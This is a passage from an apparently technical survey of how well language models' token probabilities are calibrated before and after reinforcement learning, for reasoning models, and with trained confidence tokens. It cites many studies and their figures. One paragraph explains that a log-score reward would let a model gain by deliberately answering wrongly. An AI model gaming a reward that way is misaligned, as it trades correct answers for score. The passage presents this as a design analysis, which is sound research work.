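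*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how strong this pull is in practice. With β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. Real training stops far short of that optimum. It also limits the size of each update and rescales the rewards, so its results need not follow the formula. Some developers leave out the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it.

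The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two wordings that earn the same reward, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Real networks may not preserve it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small β pushes it towards a single valid output. If an evaluator supplies an answer and its log-probability is low, the reason could then be only that training settled on another wording.

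Second, rewards based on people's preferences may favour answers for reasons other than correctness. Suppose raters like the style of B enough to add 0.3 to its reward. The expected rewards are then 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. With β = 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, so the model now gives the higher probability to the answer that is less likely to be correct.

### Calibration before and after

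The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI compared GPT-4's probabilities for the letters A to D on part of MMLU with how often each letter was right. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same post-training greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA. OpenAI published no figures for the stages in between, so the result does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning. (In the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, the damage came with preference tuning.)

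*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also compared a real base model, Llama 2, with its chat version. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat model's answers changed more when the wording changed.

Some other papers use "base" for whatever model they started from, even if it was already post-trained. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) started from the released Qwen3-8B, which is already post-trained, with its thinking mode off. They trained it on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each final answer, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did start from a pretrained-only model, Qwen2.5-7B,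 but they mainly measured the confidence the model stated. Yaldiz and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, used released Qwen3 models.

| Experiment | Starting model | Confidence | ECE before | ECE after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | pretrained only | option letter | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | pretrained only | stated | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, CommonsenseQA, 8B model | post-trained | decision token | 0.168 | 0.148 |
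| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | post-trained | response tokens | 0.311 | 0.248 |

Only GPT-4's calibration error increased. The other three models started out so overconfident that higher accuracy narrowed the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent. After training, the stated confidence had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that was right 63 per cent of the time and always claimed to be certain would get the same scores. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

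Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern. During training, average confidence on one competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across the five tests, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 per cent, but AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. They report that their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their formula, this measure cannot exceed the ECE, but the reported measure does, so they probably averaged over only the overconfident bins.

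Their definition of confidence is also puzzling. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 0.9997 to reach 0.88. The published values look more like averages per token, and there is no particular reason for those to match accuracy. The increase during training is still informative, but the size of the calibration error is less so.

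### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Yaldiz and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with each method on the same 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, and separately on 500 prompts that the models had to label safe or unsafe. They tested each model on its own task and on a related one, OpenBookQA or XSTest (a set of prompts that includes harmless ones which sound dangerous). For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

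| Test | Accuracy: start | Fine-tuned | GRPO | ECE: start | Fine-tuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Moderation | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
| XSTest | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved calibration, even on tests the models had not been trained for. GRPO usually gave higher accuracy but left most confidences close to 1. The starting models were already overconfident, so this result shows that GRPO failed to correct overconfidence but doesn't show that GRPO caused it.

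The comparison also varies more than the training method, because the fine-tuned models answered immediately, whereas the GRPO models wrote a reasoning trace first. The trace has a large effect on the probabilities. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to 99.9 per cent of them, whether or not the answer was right. GRPO reinforces some sampled responses over others, so it had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

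They then replaced a model's reasoning with a trace from another question that led to a different label. The model switched to that label in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, again assigning it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the final token merely extracts the trace's conclusion. Its probability reflects how clearly the trace points to an answer and gives little information about whether the trace is right.

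They expect GRPO to make a calibrated model overconfident too, because each reward for a right answer raises that answer's probability further. The 60/40 example supports this, but they did not test it.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

An evaluator who has questions with known answers can leave the model alone and correct its probabilities. Guo and colleagues describe three common methods.

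Temperature scaling uses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the known questions. In the 60/40 example, T = 5.9 turns 0.92 back into 0.60. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. The method relies on one T suiting every question, which is nearly true in the idealised case. If the starting probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.2, with matching rewards, training would have raised the 0.8 to 0.9994, and the same T would bring it back to 0.78. But no temperature can correct the probabilities in the example where raters liked B's style, because the wrong answer ranks first and would stay there.

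Platt scaling, for yes-or-no forecasts, fits two numbers:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

Here z is the model's score for "yes". When b = 0, this is temperature scaling with a = 1/T. The extra number b can raise or lower every forecast, so it could help with the pooled probabilities in Sengupta's test, which were too low for "yes" at every level. The method still assumes that the right correction has this S-shape.

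Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw probability never means a lower chance of being right. It fits a step function that never decreases and that minimises the squared error. If answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were right 60 per cent of the time, and an equal number with confidence between 0.9 and 1 were right 56 per cent, the method would merge the two groups and give both 0.58. Because it is flexible, it needs more data than methods that fit one or two numbers.

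Guo and colleagues often found temperature scaling the most effective on image and document classifiers, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as still widely used. All three methods assume that the known questions come from the same distribution as the new ones. Yaldiz and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by fitting corrections on part of the moderation set and applying them to XSTest as well. The ECEs of the GRPO models were:

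| Model and test | Uncorrected | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, moderation | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| 1.7B, XSTest | 0.202 | 0.109 | 0.128 |
| 8B, moderation | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.041 |
| 8B, XSTest | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.016 |

Isotonic regression carried over very well to XSTest for the larger model and much less well for the smaller one. An evaluator could not have known this without labelled XSTest questions. (Corrections for mathematics questions raise further problems, which come up with reasoning models.)

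A large drop in ECE can also overstate the improvement. *BAS* (2026) applied isotonic regression to models' confidence on SimpleQA and typically cut the ECE from between 60 and 90 per cent to low single digits. On questions this hard, a correction could achieve most of that drop by giving nearly every answer the same low probability, close to the base rate of correct answers. Evaluators should therefore check the AUROC or the Brier score too.

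### Rewards that pay for calibration

Developers can instead change the reward. One simple version is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the answer it sampled. In the 60/40 example, if the model gives A probability q, the average reward is 0.6 − q for A and 0.4 − (1 − q) for B. These are equal at q = 0.6, where training favours neither answer.

*SanSi* (2026) and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) both explain why this works. Let pₐ be the probability of option a and cₐ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average update is

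Σ pₐ·(cₐ − pₐ)·∇ln pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

since pₐ·∇ln pₐ = ∇pₐ. So the reward follows the Brier score, which is proper. In *SanSi*'s three training runs, this method gave ECEs of 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for supervised training, with similar accuracy. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the developer knows the right answer, supervised training reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option worked.

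Damani and colleagues apply the same idea to stated confidence. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the best q is p, which gives an expected reward of p². If answer A has a 0.6 probability of being right and answer B has 0.4, the best expected reward is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

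The logarithmic score would not work in the same way, because a model could get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, given with 60 per cent confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would receive 0. The score has to be bounded so that the reward for correctness outweighs anything the model could gain by being certain it is wrong.

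On HotpotQA, this training lowered the ECE of the stated confidence to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1 per cent. On the six other sets the ECE was 0.21, which is still large but less than half that of the model trained only for correctness. Damani and colleagues also measured the average probability of the answer tokens for the correctness-only model. Its ECE was 0.36, but its AUROC was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 of the stated confidence after this training. The token probabilities were far too high but still ranked answers well, and in such cases a correction afterwards can help.

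Training with a proper reward can still produce poor calibration if the algorithm distorts the reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off or otherwise disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on cells, with the log-likelihood of the real outcome as the reward. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. Three similar algorithms gave 0.04 or less. One of them was GRPO without the step that divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

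Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and a model sometimes forecasts 0.8 and sometimes 0.9. Compared with 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 gets 0.118 more reward if the event happens and 0.693 less if it doesn't. Its average reward is lower, since 0.8 × 0.118 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.044. But in a group of one 0.8 and one 0.9, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the two differences equal in size. Training then favours 0.9, because it gets the higher reward 80% of the time. In a simulation, Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO drove every forecast to the highest or lowest value available.

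Even a well-designed reward may lower accuracy. When Ma and colleagues used Damani and colleagues' reward on mathematics, average accuracy was 56.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 for ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. Correct answers tend to be the more confident ones, so reinforcing them raises confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. In their proof, they consider only the change in confidence and leave out that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. To avoid the conflict, they train the answer tokens only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration, which gave 60.8 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.128.

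To improve calibration, Yaldiz and colleagues keep GRPO for the reasoning but train the final answer token with cross-entropy. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if it is right and equal probabilities for all options if it is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced the 8B model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106 but also lowered its accuracy from 83.8 to 82.4 per cent. On OpenBookQA, the ECE fell to 0.018 and accuracy rose slightly.

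The equal-probability target prevents the final token from contradicting the reasoning, but it makes the model somewhat overconfident. If the reasoning is right with probability a and there are C options, the loss is lowest when the chosen option gets probability a + (1 − a)/C. For a = 0.6, this is 0.68 with five options and 0.80 with two.

### What a corrected probability is evidence of

A correction fitted afterwards uses only the raw score for each question with a known answer and whether the model's answer was right. The score need not have anything to do with belief. For example, if short answers in a set were right 70 per cent of the time and long ones 50 per cent, an evaluator could turn answer length into calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. A corrected score of 0.6 therefore means that answers with this raw score, on questions like these, were right about 60 per cent of the time.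 On an easier set of questions, the same raw score from the same model might be corrected to 0.85.

Recovering the starting model's probability is a different problem. According to the reward formula,

old log-odds = new log-odds − (reward gap / β)

so the evaluator would need to know β and the expected reward of both answers, and training would have to have reached its optimum. Developers seldom publish enough to check any of this. If they have released the base model, scoring the answer with that model is much simpler. The result then describes the base model, and the post-trained one may have learned things since.

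Researchers also fit most corrections to answers the model generated. Kim and Kang found that answers from other sources get lower token scores under the same prompt, so a correction fitted to generated answers could be wrong for an answer that an evaluator supplies. The evaluator would have to fit the correction to supplied answers, with right and wrong answers in the proportions expected in use.

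## Reading answers from models that reason first

A correction can only work if the raw score varies from answer to answer. When a model writes a reasoning trace first, the probability of the answer token seldom varies much, because it is almost always close to 1.

### Why the answer token is nearly certain

Yaldiz and colleagues concluded that the final token mostly copies the conclusion of the trace. Suppose a trace ends with "8 − 7 = 1, so Mary needs one more cup of sugar than of salt", and the prompt asks for the answer on the last line. Almost no token other than "1" fits there. A probability of 0.99 for "1" is reasonable as a forecast of text, because someone who has just worked out 1 will write 1, whether or not the working is correct.

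*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supports this explanation. The paper reports that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning mostly takes the answer from the words that state it and doesn't retrace the steps.

Because every confidence is close to 1, the ECE is close to the error rate. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found this for two Qwen3 models. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-8B solved 81.0 per cent of the problems in GSMHard, a difficult set of arithmetic word problems, and its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.190. On the easier GSM8K, it solved 95.8 per cent, with an ECE of 0.042.

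### Summing over traces

A model could have written many other traces for the same question, and some of them may reach a different answer. The probability of an answer takes all of them into account:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses this sum to describe reasoning models and points out that a single response shows only one of its terms. Nobody can add up all the terms. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) notes that the probability of one trace together with its answer is a lower bound on the total, but the bound is far too low to be useful. A 500-token trace with a typical token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

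Sampling solves the problem, because a model produces each trace as often as its probability requires. Suppose an evaluator samples 50 traces, each of which gives its own conclusion a probability of at least 0.99. Thirty conclude A, and the other 20 conclude something else, which leaves A at most 0.01 in each. The average probability of A is then between

30 × 0.99 / 50 = 0.594 and (30 + 20 × 0.01) / 50 = 0.604

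So A has a probability of about 0.6, although no single trace gives it a probability close to that. With 50 samples, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.07.

Counting the answers also gives 0.6. Log-probabilities add very little here because nearly all of the chance variation comes from which traces the model wrote. The variance of a single count is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and scoring the answer token reduces this by at most 0.01. An evaluator of a reasoning model therefore loses little when a company withholds log-probabilities.

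Scoring also loses most of its advantage for unlikely answers. If none of the 50 traces reached answer C, the evaluator could still append C to each one and might get an average probability of 0.0001. But that number mainly reflects how likely the model is to contradict a trace it has just written. The chance that a new trace would reach C could easily be 0.01, and estimating that chance takes more traces.

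The evaluator has to average probabilities, not log-probabilities. If A has a probability of one in a million after each of the 20 traces that reject it, the mean log-probability of A is about −5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.6.

Ranking complete responses by probability can also pick the wrong answer. Suppose 30 different traces, each with a probability of 0.02, end in answer A, and one trace with a probability of 0.4 ends in answer B. The most probable response ends in B, but A is the more probable answer, with a total of 0.6. Arzhantsev and colleagues therefore sharpen the summed probabilities of the answers instead of the probabilities of whole responses. In this example, squaring 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises A's probability to 0.69. This helps a model settle on its best answer, but it would make a calibrated 0.6 overconfident.

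### Three probabilities for one answer

An evaluator can thus read three quite different numbers for the same answer. The values here are invented:

| Probability of A | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with no trace | 0.15 | How likely the model is to answer A straight away |
| After one trace | 0.99 | Whether this trace concludes A |
| Averaged over traces | 0.60 | How often the model's reasoning leads to A |

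Nakkiran and colleagues found that the immediate probability is well calibrated in base models. On a long calculation, a low immediate probability may mean only that the model cannot do it in one step. The averaged probability accounts for the reasoning the model is about to do, so it better predicts what the model will answer in normal use. It may not match the model's accuracy, because many traces can share the same mistake. The probability after one trace would be about 0.01 if the evaluator had sampled one of the other 20 traces.

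One can also average over continuations of a partial trace. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) fixed the first part of a trace, sampled many continuations and recorded their final answers, using sixteen open models and four sets of questions. In one example, most continuations from an early point in the trace ended in the answer 12, while most from a later point ended in 18. A measure of uncertainty alone can miss such a reversal, because two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same entropy as they would with 0.2 and 0.8.

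It follows from the sum that this probability stays the same on average as the model reasons. If the probability of A starts at 0.6, its average after 100 tokens, taken over all the traces the model might write, is still 0.6. It moves towards 0 or 1 in individual traces, but these movements cancel out. If the average drifted steadily towards one answer, the evaluator would be measuring something else.

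### Forcing an answer partway

Sampling continuations from many points takes a lot of compute. Stopping the trace and making the model answer immediately takes less. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. They appended the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, then recorded the model's answer. After the last change in this forced answer, further reasoning made no difference to it.

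With Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of cases, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. However, these averages cover very different tasks. The next table gives the share of cases in which the answer never changed, for Qwen3-4B and for all the models tested (four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort):

| Task | Qwen3-4B | All models |
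|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 8–31% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 54–88% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87–99% |

On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's answer changed about 80 per cent of the time. Excluding changes that lasted only a sentence or two lowers the figure only to 76.5 per cent. "Decide early" is therefore a fair description of choosing a tool, but not of solving a mathematics problem.

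Larger models show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each trace at various points, applied the softmax to the scores for the letters A to D, and checked how well this forced choice predicted the model's final answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the forced choice predicted the final answer well from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, its accuracy in predicting the final answer started near chance and improved gradually.

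Another model also read the same partial traces and reported whether the text had reached an answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the two methods improved was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the forced answers improved at nearly the same rate as the written reasoning. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, with average differences of 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond.

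*The Last Word Often Wins* reports an even clearer case of a model settling on its answer late. When the researchers stopped the model after its first step, it could give fewer than 4 per cent of the correct answers it eventually reached.

A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines questions about images that a model answered wrongly. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led, and it stayed ahead to the end. Since the analysis covers only errors, it can't show how often reasoning moves a model from a wrong answer to the right one.

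### Is a forced answer the model's own?

The main objection to this method is that an interrupted trace is unusual input. A model rarely sees reasoning that breaks off mid-argument and is followed at once by an answer, so the answer it gives may be a product of the interruption. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the network's internal activations. In small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probes became more accurate as the trace went on, while the forced answers did not. The researchers suggest that the unusual input may be why forced answers did worse in smaller models.

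Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested the objection. They saved complete traces from two models on three sets of mathematics problems, cut them at many points, and used two different wordings to ask for an answer at each cut. The two wordings produced different answers 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16 per cent of the time towards the end. Both wordings were about equally accurate overall, so neither was simply a bad prompt.

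A forced answer can also stay the same across several cuts and still differ from the final answer. On one problem, a model's forced answer was 37 at ten successive cuts, but when it finished reasoning it correctly answered 46. Mo and colleagues measured how common this is in 1,500 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model. When they stopped each trace as soon as three successive forced answers agreed, 50.5 per cent of the answers were right, compared with 90.7 per cent for the complete traces. In a separate analysis, two annotators read 134 cases in which the forced answers had agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in 24.6 per cent of the cases and had not yet settled on any answer in 56.7 per cent. They attributed the rest to artefacts of the answer format.

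These results are evidence against treating the top forced answer early in a trace as the model's belief, but that answer's probability can still be useful. If the model spreads its probability over many answers, a small change of wording can easily change which one ranks first. Mo and colleagues also tested DEER, a method that stops the reasoning when the model gives a trial answer a high enough probability at a natural break. With 28 per cent fewer tokens, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best of 3,520 rules based on agreement lowered it by 6.0 points.

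An evaluator who forces answers should record the whole distribution, try at least two wordings, and cut the trace at the end of a step. Sampling continuations avoids the unusual input that forcing creates, because the model finishes the trace itself. But it measures the answer the model eventually reaches, which may differ from the one it could give if it had to stop.

### Scores from the whole response

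The token probabilities in the reasoning trace may also indicate confidence, since a model may assign low probability to a wrong step even when it assigns high probability to its final answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues tested this with five open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used 2,019 test questions from GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP, a set of simple word problems.

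Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer tokens alone in all 15 combinations of model and question set. With geometric means instead of ordinary averages, this held in 14. Token probabilities started out similar in right and wrong responses, then on average gradually rose in the right ones and fell in the wrong ones.

An average token probability still need not match accuracy, and on hard questions it did not. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

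| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.169 | 0.057 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |

If the model was overconfident throughout on GSMHard, its mean whole-response score there was about 0.81. In that case, the score barely changed from GSM8K to GSMHard while accuracy fell by more than half, so the good match on GSM8K was partly luck. The score does contain some information, since its Brier score on GSM8K was 0.131, compared with 0.145 for always predicting 0.824. But the method rates a complete response, so an evaluator can't apply it to a bare answer placed in the prompt.

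**Self-verification.** The researchers also measured P(True). The usual method sends the question and response to the model again in a new prompt. Another method adds the verification question to the end of the original response, so the software can reuse its earlier computation. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88 per cent on average and gave an equal or lower ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations. In the other five, the ECE was higher, sometimes much higher. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSMHard, it was 0.481, compared with 0.251 for the usual method.

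Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and developers normally use it only in training. The researchers kept the trace and answer fixed, turned dropout on, and scored the answer tokens several times. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. If one run gives "1" a probability of 0.99, another gives it 0.01, and "2" gets the rest in each, the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. Confidence is 1 minus the disagreement, or 0.363, even though each run is nearly certain. About five runs were enough for a stable result.

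On GSMHard, dropout had the lowest ECE of all six scores for every model, between 0.028 and 0.188. But for four of the five models, its Brier score there was worse than that from always predicting the model's overall accuracy. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from lower confidence in general, and little from telling right answers from wrong ones. The method also depends on the dropout rate, which the researchers chose using 100 labelled questions for each model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on those 100 questions from GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the ECE from 0.159 to 0.510. Because the trace is fixed, dropout also does not measure uncertainty about which trace the model will write.

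Recalibrating with either isotonic regression or Platt-style scaling reduced the ECE in most cases, and 50 labelled questions were often enough for a large improvement. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. Hard questions required fewer labels because even a small random sample of them contains many confident mistakes.

The corrections transferred unevenly. The answer tokens of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K had these ECEs after isotonic regression fitted on different data:

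| Source of the correction | ECE on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 0.166 |
| Same model, GSM8K | 0.056 |
| Same model, GSMHard | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.624 |

In the other direction, a correction fitted on GSM8K improved the same model's calibration on GSMHard. When nearly every raw score is close to 1, a correction mostly replaces those scores with the accuracy on the questions used to fit it. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, the corrected answer-token scores had a Brier score of 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.210 from giving every answer the model's accuracy as its score.

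### Training two tokens to report confidence

Developers can also train a model to produce a useful number after the trace. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, introduce a method called CREDO, short for "confidence readout". They add two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence (H) and one for low (L). The model writes its solution, then a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and then one of the two tokens. The confidence is their relative probability:

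confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

If H has a probability of 0.54 and L has 0.36, the confidence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6, whichever token the model then writes.

Reinforcement learning trains the solution for correctness, while a squared-error loss trains the confidence directly. The model answers each question eight times. The confidence target for each response is the average of its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight responses that were right. If five of the eight are right, the target is 0.8125 for a right response and 0.3125 for a wrong one. The method also gives extra weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes when it trains the solutions.

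This target combines the chance that one particular trace is right with the model's average accuracy over traces. Fan and colleagues prove that the ideal confidence under this target gives the first a weight of 0.5625 and the second a weight of 0.4375. If a trace has a 0.9 chance of being right and the model gets the question right half the time, the ideal confidence is 0.725. The target makes training less noisy, but even perfect training would move the model's confidence away from the chance that this response is correct.

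They trained Qwen3-8B with CREDO and with three other methods that ask the model to state a number. The results are averages over three training runs, seven mathematics sets and four programming sets:

| Method | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
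| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

The confidence clearly distinguished right responses from wrong ones. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 68.2 per cent and the Brier score was 0.091. A constant confidence of 0.682 would have scored 0.217. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects but still better than with the other methods. The ECE was 0.138 for models trained on mathematics and tested on code, and 0.117 the other way round.

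Part of the advantage in AUROC comes from having a continuous number. Replacing the stated number with its expected value, computed from the digit probabilities, raised GRPO's AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 but left its ECE almost unchanged at 0.192.

### A trained report

A base model's probability for "Paris" is a by-product of predicting text. Its training didn't label answers as true or false, so a match between the probability and the facts shows something about what the model learned. CREDO's two tokens never occur in ordinary text. They start with some meaning because Fan and colleagues copied their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network) from the words "high" and "low", and the prompt tells the model to choose H if its answer is more likely right than wrong. But the calibration comes mainly from the loss, which compares the tokens' relative probability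 with the results of a grading program. With different targets, the same procedure could train the tokens to indicate something else, such as whether the answer is an even number.

Fan and colleagues tested how much this training matters. In one version, they kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward. On mathematics, the ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.262 in the training run they used for the comparison. The AUROC fell only from 0.933 to 0.869, so the tokens still ranked responses well despite being poorly calibrated. In another comparison, they trained a model with ordinary GRPO and added a separate classifier to predict whether each response was right. Its ECE of 0.106 and AUROC of 0.902 were nearly as good as CREDO's. This suggests that the model's internal state after a response contains a good deal of information about whether the response is right, and that a readout trained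 on graded answers can extract it.

P(True) lies between these two kinds of number. It also concerns whether an answer is correct, but it relies on what the model has already learned about the words "True" and "False", and an evaluator can read it without training the model on graded answers.

A trained report's reliability depends on the quality of its labels and on how well its training matches new cases, so an evaluator has to check both. CREDO learned from mathematics and programming problems that a program could grade, and from responses the model itself had written. The two tokens would still give a number between 0 and 1 for an answer that an evaluator supplies, or for a question that nobody can grade, but neither the training nor the tests show that this number would be calibrated.

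## Whether the probability behaves like a belief

Suppose a table gives, for each month, the share of days on which it rained in London over the past century. As long as the climate stays the same, the table is calibrated, but nobody would say that it believes anything. Its number for the month doesn't change when rain starts falling, and nothing happens as a result of the number. A finer table, with an entry for every pattern of cloud and wind, would separate wet days from dry ones much better, but nobody would say that it has beliefs either.

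Good calibration therefore does not settle whether a language model's probability for an answer is anything like a belief. That depends on how the probability fits with the model's other probabilities, whether it predicts what the model does, and how it changes when the model is given new evidence.

### Two accounts of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

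- Accuracy: the measured beliefs are mostly right on claims where the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: they roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and don't change when only the wording changes.
- Uniformity: the same method of measurement works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model uses them, in the way one uses a belief, to work out what to write.

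Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But accuracy can only be tested on claims whose truth is settled, and on those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think accuracy alone can't identify a belief, and they say the same of coherence.

The criteria were written for representations inside the network, where a researcher can test whether the model uses a representation by editing it and watching the output. Suppose some pattern of activations encodes "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If a researcher pushes the pattern towards "false" and the model stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the model was using it. A log-probability needs a different test because it comes at the end of the computation. It determines how often the model writes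 a token, but that is true of every output probability, including those for commas. The relevant test is whether the probability of "True" in one prompt predicts what the model will advise or do in another.

On the interpretationist view, whether a system has beliefs depends only on its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use Goldstein and Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The rain table has no beliefs on this view because it takes no actions. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in a language model, because models did little except produce text and nobody could pay them for winning a bet. Models that work as agents now provide much more behaviour to predict.

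### The sceptical case

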